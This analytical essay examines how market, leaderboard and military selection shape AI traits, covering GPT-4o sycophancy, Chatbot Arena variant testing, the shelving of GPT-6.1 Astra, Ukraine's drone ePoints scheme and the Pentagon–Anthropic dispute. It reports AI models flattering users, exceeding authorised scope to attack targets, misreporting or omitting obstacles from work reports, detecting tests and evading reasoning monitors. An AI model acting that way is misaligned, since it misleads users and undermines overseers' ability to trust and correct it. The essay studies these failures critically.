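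OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. A sycophancy test covers only a trait that has already caused trouble. The company also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. This could catch more faults, because nobody needs to have predicted them. It is also a harder promise to keep, because the person who objects has only an impression to set against favourable test results.

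### Do users prefer flattery?

The A/B test suggests that people like a more flattering model, at least at first. But the update also changed memory and training data, so some users may have liked those changes instead. OpenAI published no figures on how strong the preference was.

The test also covered only early reactions. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Thumbs-up data have the same weakness. A user who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up immediately and lose money six months later, and the data don't connect the loss to the answer.

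People who like a flattering model's answers may not keep returning to it. They might tire of constant praise or grow attached to it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign users to two versions that differed only in flattery and follow both groups for months.

The later history of GPT-4o suggests that at least some people grow attached to a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company restored it within 24 hours because paying customers asked for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style that some users had become attached to.

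This is weak evidence about flattery in particular. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update by then, so these users weren't campaigning for the most sycophantic version. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers also wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. Still, a vocal minority of customers kept a model in ChatGPT for six months after OpenAI first removed it.

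### Retirement and what outlasts it

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it cited low usage, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model on a given day. eWEEK's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the expenses of keeping a little-used model, including user support, testing, safety monitoring and computing power.

Usage is a poor measure of how much people value a model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so many people who might have preferred it couldn't choose it. A small percentage can also be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000. And the figure gives equal weight to someone who would hardly notice the change and someone who talks to the model every evening.

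A few days before GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to keep the model's character without OpenAI. Retirement from ChatGPT greatly reduced the model's fitness, but the original weights remained in use because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers through its API, the service that lets other programs call a model.

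Complaints from people who miss a retired model can also influence its successors. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI promised improvements to personality and creativity and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", eWEEK reported. These changes could bring back GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery, but only if OpenAI can measure the two separately.

Newer models didn't last long either. OpenAI had cited improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as a reason users could do without GPT-4o. Yet it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May the company retired two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5, citing limited usage in its *Model Release Notes*. Because models are replaced so quickly, a trait stays common only if it reappears in the next version.

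### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Developers also compare models in public. On Chatbot Arena, a website that became the best-known ranking of AI systems, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to build models that win these votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could privately test several variants on the Arena before a release and retract scores they didn't like. At the extreme, Meta tested 27 private variants in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

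Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the model variants are equally good. If 27 variants have identical ability and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. A company that publishes only this score gives the public a false impression of the model, even though it reports the test result accurately.

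In practice some variants really are better at winning votes. Animal breeders deal with the same mixture when they choose a cow that gave a lot of milk in one year, because part of her yield came from good genes and part from good weather. They estimate the gain in the next generation with a formula:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² (heritability) is the fraction of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the gain that remains in the offspring. Suppose the 27 variants also differ in real ability, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half of the variation in scores then comes from real ability, so h² is 0.5. The best score will be about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points will remain when new voters test the same variant.

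Those 14 points measure how well a model wins votes on the Arena, which isn't the same as how useful it is. Voters might favour accurate answers, but also confident, friendly or nicely formatted ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that models could overfit to the Arena, improving at what its voters reward rather than in general. Training on even a limited amount of Arena data raised scores on a test of similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms, but this is weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

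Access to these data was uneven too. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A company with more of the voters' questions and choices can learn their tastes more accurately, and its next models will probably do better with those voters. Meta's gain from privately testing 27 variants depends on how different the variants were and how many votes each received, so the count alone doesn't show how large the gain was.

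### What rivals can copy

Competitors can also use public rankings to decide which models to imitate. A rival can see a successful model's answers, prices and published scores, and unless someone stops it, it can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in its November 2026 models.

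A rival can't see the private tests or the balance of reward signals behind a model's answers. In early 2025, a competitor might reasonably have copied OpenAI's idea of training on thumbs-up data. Without OpenAI's main reward signal, the competitor's model might have become more sycophantic than the original. Companies can also copy each other's safeguards, provided these are published. After OpenAI explained what had gone wrong, any developer could add a sycophancy test without first going through a similar scandal.

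### Cost and speed

A model that costs too much to run won't spread, however good its answers are, so OpenAI advertises its models' efficiency as well as their quality. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that in a simulated test of computer use the model completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises that the next version will give better results with less text and at lower cost.

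Customers benefit from all of this, but comparing agents on time and cost also puts cautious ones at a disadvantage. An agent that stops to ask for permission has to wait for a reply, and one that checks its work twice uses more computing power. If two agents finish the same tasks and a company compares them only on time and cost, it will choose the one that asks and checks less. The company may not notice the loss of caution for a long time, because most unapproved steps do no harm.

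### Reliability as a selling point

Customers have reasons to reject a careless agent, though. A business that lets an AI system update its customer records wants the system to follow instructions and leave everything else alone. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra partly as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best acts as people intend. On the launch page, it told buyers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence.

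The page supported this with a new test, which OpenAI built after hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation during a security exercise that summer. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the commercial product, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI attributed the better alignment to changes throughout training, from how it chose data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning.

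Here, selection worked in people's favour. A dangerous fault became public, buyers had reason to worry about it, and the company worked to remove it and advertised the result. Flattery became a commercial liability in 2025 once enough people noticed it.

But a different test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, simulated a setting in which a model could attack a target through software the target relied on. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out these unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A score of 0% on one test therefore doesn't mean a model stays within its authority in general. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the model's system card (its published safety report) saying that an absence of observed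 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its pre-release tests were by then much broader than in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers obedience to restrictions and warnings, deception about coding work, and outside evaluations by the UK institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research.

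GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on this kind of test. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises reports that the model behaved more deceptively, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to exceed the scope of its task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and how it reported its work.

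Mint reports that the same model showed less "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised action.

The two traits plausibly go together. An agent that gives up easily stops when it lacks a password or a permission, while a persistent one looks for another way. If training rewards finished tasks, a workaround scores higher than a request for help. A report that leaves out the workaround may score higher still with a grader who reads only the report. Developers who select for persistence could therefore also get unauthorised action and misleading reports, unless they measure those separately and count them against the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had no test for the trait that caused the trouble, but in September 2026 it did, and the test results outweighed the commercial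 case for a release, even though Anthropic launched a competing model the same day.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions. That makes sense if the faults came from the last stage of training. If they were already in the underlying model, later versions could inherit them, and further training might make them rarer without removing them.

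On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers some of the same alignment tests for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted the model for professional work such as financial modelling, and said that the model's slides and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely.

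According to thezvi's account of its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. Misleading reports were one reason for shelving GPT-6.1, so a related fault reached customers in the next release. These comparisons are with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much the extra weeks of work achieved.

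The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both make its other scores harder to trust. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, so a company that releases whatever passes will unintentionally favour models that can detect tests. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores for a newer model mean OpenAI is losing ground. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

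Customers are unlikely to correct this fault, because they may never learn that an agent's report left out an obstacle and so can't easily prefer a model that would have mentioned it. By contrast, they can see at once whether a set of slides follows their directions, and they will pay for a model that gets it right. Commercial selection should therefore favour the kinds of reliability that buyers can check. For other kinds, buyers depend on the seller to run tests and act on the results.

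Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An outside authority wouldn't have the same stake in sales, but it would need access to the unreleased model and tests of its own, because if it relied only on the company's results, it would miss whatever the company missed.

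## How militaries and governments select among AI systems

Most customers depend on the seller's tests, but a government can run its own and refuse to buy until a system passes. Military markets also have far fewer buyers than ordinary ones. In November 2026 NATO opened a marketplace for counter-drone equipment. According to Großwald's *NATO Opens a Counter-Drone Marketplace* (2026), a NATO agency picked 16 systems from five firms. Allies can buy these systems without a further tender, so one agency's choice can spread a design across much of the alliance.

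Armed forces keep many of their tests secret, so outsiders can't check the results and rivals can't easily learn why a system was chosen. Their opponents also adapt. A drone that works well in spring may fail by autumn because the enemy has learned to jam its radio link.

The full effects of some weaknesses appear only in combat. In autumn 2025, cloud and rain limited Ukrainian drone flights around the city of Pokrovsk. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, a senior Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city in rain or fog, compared with no more than ten otherwise. A trial could have shown that the drones flew badly in rain, but not how well the enemy would exploit that weakness.

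### From requirement to replacement

A military usually states a requirement, runs trials, buys a system, uses it and eventually replaces it. Different traits matter at each step.

Militaries often favour drones that have long range and resist jamming, which floods the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. Ukraine has used drones with computer-vision software from the company NORDA Dynamics because they cope better with heavy jamming than manually flown ones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Russian developers announced serial production of a similar drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. They say it can strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

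A requirement for resistance to jamming can favour autonomy even when buyers didn't ask for it. Fibre-optic drones meet the same requirement with a person in control until impact, because the pilot steers them through a thin trailing cable that jamming doesn't affect. Censor.NET's *Half million drones for front* (2026) reports that the supply of these and some other types of drone to Ukrainian forces grew significantly in early 2026. The cable limits a fibre-optic drone's range, so these drones will probably coexist with autonomous ones.

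Trials favour systems that are predictable and obedient, because testers can repeat a task to see whether the system does the same thing each time and can check that it stops on command. Both qualities are harder to judge in battle, where nobody can repeat an attack under the same conditions.

Buyers favour drones that are cheap and easy to manufacture, because armies lose them by the thousand. They also favour suppliers who accept their terms. Once drones are in use, speed and familiar controls matter more. A former drone pilot told Business Insider that units want the specific drone their operators are used to (report reproduced in Low, 2026, *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*).

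Armies replace a system when the enemy finds a countermeasure, so designs that users can alter should last longer. Ukrainian units can now order components such as communication equipment as well as finished drones, according to Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus*. A unit could change a drone's radio without waiting for a new model.

### How points become orders

Ukraine's ePoints scheme ties purchases directly to results in combat. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment. The government first tried the scheme in 2024 and connected it to an online store, Brave1 Market, in August 2025. An order now goes through four steps:

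1. A unit hits a target and uploads the footage to DELTA, the military's digital map and reporting system. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).
2. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage and award points.
3. The unit chooses a product and orders it from the manufacturer.
4. The state pays and arranges delivery through a platform called DOT-Chain Defence.

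In the store's first year, more than 400 units ordered equipment worth about a billion dollars, and average delivery time for items in stock fell to seven days, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard* (2026).

Ukraine classifies the full list of point values, but officials have disclosed some. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that destroying a tank earns 40 points and damaging one earns 20. Killing a soldier at first earned 2 points and later 6. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it earns 12 after another increase in autumn 2025. If destroying a tank still earns 40, it now earns as much as killing just over three soldiers, down from twenty.

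Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, attributes the change to Russian tactics. Russia pulled its vehicles back because drones were destroying them so quickly, and relied more on small groups of infantry. Ukraine then raised the reward for attacking infantry. Livestock breeders also change their selection criteria from time to time, but they have no adversary who studies the new criteria and responds.

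Russian losses rose after the autumn increase in the reward. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports a record of more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in March 2026, which Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, attributes to the higher reward. But these are official Ukrainian figures, and Russia was also sending masses of infantry at Ukrainian positions. Soldiers also differ on whether the points motivate them. The former pilot in Low says that the points "absolutely" changed which targets soldiers pursue, while a drone commander quoted in Rewards Recognition Network says his unit is "not chasing after points".

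### Which designs multiply

Each order adds copies of a design, so the scheme gives an unusually direct measure of fitness. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 each. At that rate, a 12-point hit earns a unit about $1,380 of equipment.

Suppose a unit can buy a manually flown drone for $500 or a self-guiding one for $1,000. Both hit their targets half the time in clear conditions, but jamming cuts the manually flown drone's hit rate to 20%.

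| Conditions | Earned per dollar, cheap drone | Earned per dollar, self-guiding drone |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | $1.38 | $0.69 |
| Jamming | $0.55 | $0.69 |

Without jamming, the cheap drone earns more than its replacement costs, so a unit could buy more of them each month. With jamming, the self-guiding drone is the better buy, but neither drone earns enough to replace itself, so the unit needs other supplies. The prices and hit rates are invented, but they show that because the scheme pays for hits, AI guidance spreads only where it produces enough extra hits to justify its cost.

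Military units ordered more than 590,000 drones in the first nine months of 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026). They ordered interceptors most often, followed by small copters that a pilot flies into the target. Orders for fixed-wing attack drones grew fastest, peaking at six times their level at the start of the year. Units spent the most on bombers.

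These figures don't separate the effect of the points from the effect of the war. Units would want interceptors under any scheme because Russia sends attack drones. A model may also get more hits than an equally good rival because the most skilled unit prefers it. Manufacturers can see how many missions their product has completed and which units use it most, so they could correct for some of this.

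Most drones still reach the front in other ways. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* that one in five drones bought by Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency goes through DOT-Chain Defence, which also handles orders that units pay for from their budgets. But success with points can influence central procurement, because the Ministry of Defence uses data from these orders, along with other combat data, to set its requirements, according to the ministry's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

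A scheme that rewards proven designs could leave little room for new ones. Ukraine counters this by letting units order small attack drones that haven't yet been officially registered, dev.ua reports. It also multiplies the points for innovative uses of unmanned systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*.

### What the points leave out

A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles others had already disabled. These attacks earn points and use up drones but do little further damage.

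In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), US Army lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski expect the points scheme to improve compliance with the law of war, because reviewers can examine the footage and soldiers presumably earn points only for lawful attacks. They also concede that a unit might not submit footage of a questionable attack, or might strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. Their argument is plausible for the attacks that units submit, but those are the least likely to be unlawful.

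The scheme also has no obvious way to reward restraint. Suppose one guidance program breaks off an attack when it can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, while another continues. Unless the scheme deducts points for wrongful attacks, the second program would collect more confirmed hits, and caution would become rarer even if no commander wanted it to.

Hits are also an incomplete measure of military success. The analyst Michael Kofman said in a Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that killing infantry won't be enough to win the war, and that Ukraine is also working on coordination between drone units and strikes deeper behind the front. The government has widened the scheme to address some of these gaps. It now awards points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation, and Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that capturing a soldier earns ten times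 as many points as killing one.

What the footage omits may also affect later systems. Developers already use videos of verified strikes to train AI models, according to Censor.NET. If most of the training data comes from those videos, it will include many successful attacks but few attacks that a pilot rightly called off.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic as a supplier because of the limits the company placed on its model, Claude. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused to let a private vendor decide how the department operated. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*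 (2026) reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which went much further than cancelling a contract worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Anthropic sued in two courts over designations under two different laws and got opposite results.

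In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the department's risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of how the company's technology works.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that its motives didn't matter. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson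 dissented, writing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers.

After the September ruling, the department could continue removing Claude and could bar contractors from using it in their defence work. The decision didn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect. Anthropic disagreed with the appeals court and was considering seeking further review.

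OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. The company said the contract allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that account is right, the department objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to enforce them.

It is therefore hard to say which trait the department selected against. It could be Claude's refusals, which later models may inherit through training, or the terms of Anthropic's contracts, or the company's public criticism. Replacing Claude removes all of these from military use, along with any skills its competitors lack. Other companies can learn from the case that they may lose government work if they set such limits. But the limits can persist in Claude as long as Anthropic has enough civilian customers who accept or value them.

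### One base model for soldiers and civilians

When a military adapts a company's commercial model, both the civilian and military versions inherit the base model's faults. If commercial training has made the base model prone to flattery, the military version may tell an officer that a poor plan is sound. Anyone who finds a weakness in the public version can also try to exploit it in the military version, even if the adaptations are secret.

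The military version also depends on its maker for improvements. An armed force that accepts every update risks an unwelcome change in behaviour, which the appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear. Keeping a fixed copy avoids this risk but means missing later repairs and new abilities. A dispute like the one with Anthropic gives armed forces a reason to keep their own copies and adapt them separately. If they did, their versions would diverge from the maker's.

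Changes made to a model for military use don't automatically reach civilian models. Secrecy prevents a company from putting classified data or weights into a public product. Methods transfer more easily, because an engineer who learns how to make a model work with a poor connection can use the same technique on a delivery robot. A company may also prefer to maintain one model rather than two. If it weakens refusals in the base model to satisfy a military customer, civilian users get that change too.

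Governments sometimes give companies military data. In September 2026 Britain's defence ministry opened a Ukrainian dataset of more than six million object detections to up to twelve British firms, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). The firms are to train models for drone swarms, so the first products will be military. Their engineers could later apply what they learn to civilian drones, although there is little public evidence of how often this happens.

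### Rivalry and control

Hendrycks argues that competition between countries, and between companies, will push people to hand more and more decisions to AI. In his account, overseers check a system carefully at first, then drop the checks after months without an error because checking takes time. He expects countries that resist to fall behind. He also expects systems with weaker constraints to do better, because they have more options.

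The drone war in Ukraine supports part of this. Jamming has led both Ukraine and Russia to let software steer drones during the final approach, when the pilot may have lost contact. But in the Russian design a person still chooses the target, so developers have handed over to software a narrow task that the pilot can't reliably perform, which is far less than letting an AI system run a campaign.

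Commanders also have strong reasons of their own to keep control of AI systems. They can't plan around a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict, and it may attack their own troops. The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic for a similar reason: it wanted a model that would follow its orders rather than its maker's restrictions. This is evidence that militaries won't readily accept systems that ignore instructions, but commanders' control doesn't protect people harmed by a system that follows orders.

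Existing rules slow delegation without preventing it. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty to ban them.

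Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where waiting for a person means losing, such as intercepting a fast missile. For slower decisions, such as whether to launch an offensive, a commander loses little by taking an hour to check a machine's advice. That could change if an opponent began making those decisions in minutes and winning because of it.

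## How the number of systems and of competing institutions changes the outcome

An army or company that expects a faster rival has a reason to drop its checks. The strength of this pressure depends partly on the number of competitors. But "many AI systems" can mean many running instances, distinct lineages or competing institutions, and one of these numbers can grow while the others stay the same.

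### Instances, lineages and institutions

A company can run a thousand times as many instances of a model by renting more computers, but this adds no variation. It does increase the number of times rare behaviour occurs. If a model handles a billion conversations a day, a fault that appears once in a million conversations appears a thousand times a day.

Larger samples make small differences easier to measure. Suppose about half of users approve of a model's answers. With 100 ratings, the measured approval rate will typically be off by 5 percentage points through chance. With a million ratings, the typical error is 0.05 points. A developer could miss a one-point advantage in the small sample but not in the large one.

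Institutions do most of the selecting among the variants that lineages produce. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the industry's supply chain, counts 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample, 79 released by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal-sized firms score 1,000, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

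By that conversion, the developers of frontier models were equivalent to about 20 equal firms (an index of about 490). Usage on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models, was equivalent to about nine (1,150), and cloud computing to about seven (1,410). OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the wider market may be more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter. The count of 164 models overstates the number of independent competitors.

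### The chance that one variant takes over

When there are few lineages, luck has a large say in which traits spread. A standard formula, which goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura's work in the 1960s, gives the chance that a new variant in one of N lineages eventually takes over all of them:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's advantage, so s = 0.02 means its carriers leave 2% more successors than the others. As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N, the chance of takeover by drift alone.

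| Effect of the variant | Takeover chance, 5 lineages | Takeover chance, 500 lineages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% advantage | 21.6% | 3.9% |
| None | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 2% disadvantage | 18.4% | Practically zero |

Among five lineages, a variant with a 2% advantage is barely more likely to take over than one with no advantage, and a slightly worse variant is barely less likely to. Among 500, the same 2% advantage makes takeover about twenty times as likely as it would be by chance. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift when the number of lineages (N) times the size of the advantage (s) is well above 1. Here that product is 0.1 for five lineages and 10 for 500.

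If every lineage produces new variants at the same rate, 500 lineages produce a hundred times as many as five do. Useful variants therefore take over about 18 times as often in the larger population, even though each one's chance of taking over drops from 21.6% to 3.9%.

The formula also covers imitation, in which no system has offspring. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that copy the strategies of more successful ones. The model's takeover probability reduces to the formula above if one strategy's payoff always exceeds the other's by the same amount.

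But the formula fits AI badly. It treats all lineages as equally large, though a handful of models have most of the users. It starts a variant in a single lineage, but one default update can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, and several companies may adopt a published method within months. It also keeps s constant until the takeover is complete, but in a market that replaces its models within a year, the advantage may vanish before then.

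Chance also works differently for companies than in the formula, where luck overwhelms a 2% advantage among five lineages because nobody is measuring that advantage. A company with millions of ratings can measure it and deliberately keep the better variant. The remaining luck comes from contracts, lawsuits and outages, which affect a whole company at once. Some advantages are also large enough that the number of lineages hardly matters. At s = 0.5, the formula gives a probability of about 63% for both five and 500 lineages.

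The formula is still a useful warning against inferring causes from outcomes. If all five leading models share a minor habit, that is weak evidence that the habit helped any of them succeed.

### How much models from different companies differ

Lineages add variation only if they differ, and models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

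Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When both models in one pair, from Google and the company Writer, were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Later studies point the same way:

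- On Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions.
- On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
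- On 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some errors that they made with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) calls this result exploratory. It rests on about a dozen shared errors and isn't statistically significant.

When models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging several models' forecasts helps little. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people at 0.2 to about 2.1. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from other research. A surprising event also makes all forecasters look wrong together, which raises the correlation even if their reasoning has no shared flaw.

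Models can make the same errors without sharing an ancestor. They learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's outputs. Some questions also have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Better models get the sound questions right, so flawed questions make up more of what they still get "wrong". This could partly explain the finding that accurate models make similar errors.

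Exam answers are also weak evidence of traits such as caution. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed widely in OpenAI's test of unauthorised action, so conduct can vary a lot even between models from one company. These studies mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for the leading models of late 2026.

Selection changes a population more slowly when its models are alike. If a share p of lineages has a trait and the rest lack it, one generation of selection changes p by an amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when half the lineages have the trait and 0.0475 when 95% do, so the same advantage changes p about a fifth as fast. If every model has a fault, customers can't select against it by switching supplier.

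Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none, because the firms often made the same decision about an applicant.

The same research found that when one model grades others, it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who uses a model to choose among candidates will tend to keep those that share its errors, which could make similar models even more alike.

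### Selection among companies

Companies also grow and shrink, so a trait can become more common overall even as it becomes rarer within each company. Suppose companies A and B each run 100 systems, of which 90 are cautious in A and 10 in B. Over the next year, the cautious share falls by two percentage points in both, but A grows by half because customers trust it, while B stays the same size. The cautious share across both companies then rises from 50% to 56%.

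| | Systems before | Cautious before | Systems after | Cautious after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 90 (90%) | 150 | 132 (88%) |
| Company B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Both | 200 | 100 (50%) | 250 | 140 (56%) |

The overall cautious share rises from 50% to 56%, although it falls within both companies. Treating the companies as the individuals, the Price equation splits this rise into a gain of 8 percentage points from company A's faster growth and a loss of 2 percentage points from the declines inside the companies.

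This result depends on a large difference between the companies. If 52% of A's systems and 48% of B's had been cautious, the same growth would have added only 0.4 points, and the overall share of cautious systems would have fallen to 48.4%. The evidence that models make similar errors matters here too, because when companies' systems behave alike, customers have little reason to prefer one company over another, and changes within the companies largely determine the outcome.

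The gain doesn't last, either. If the pattern repeats every year, the cautious share peaks at about 72% in the seventh year. By then A runs nearly everything, so its growth can no longer raise the average much, while caution keeps falling by two points a year inside A. Company growth can protect a trait indefinitely only if new companies with more of it keep appearing or the losses inside companies stop.

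With so few companies, drift could also easily look like a verdict on caution.

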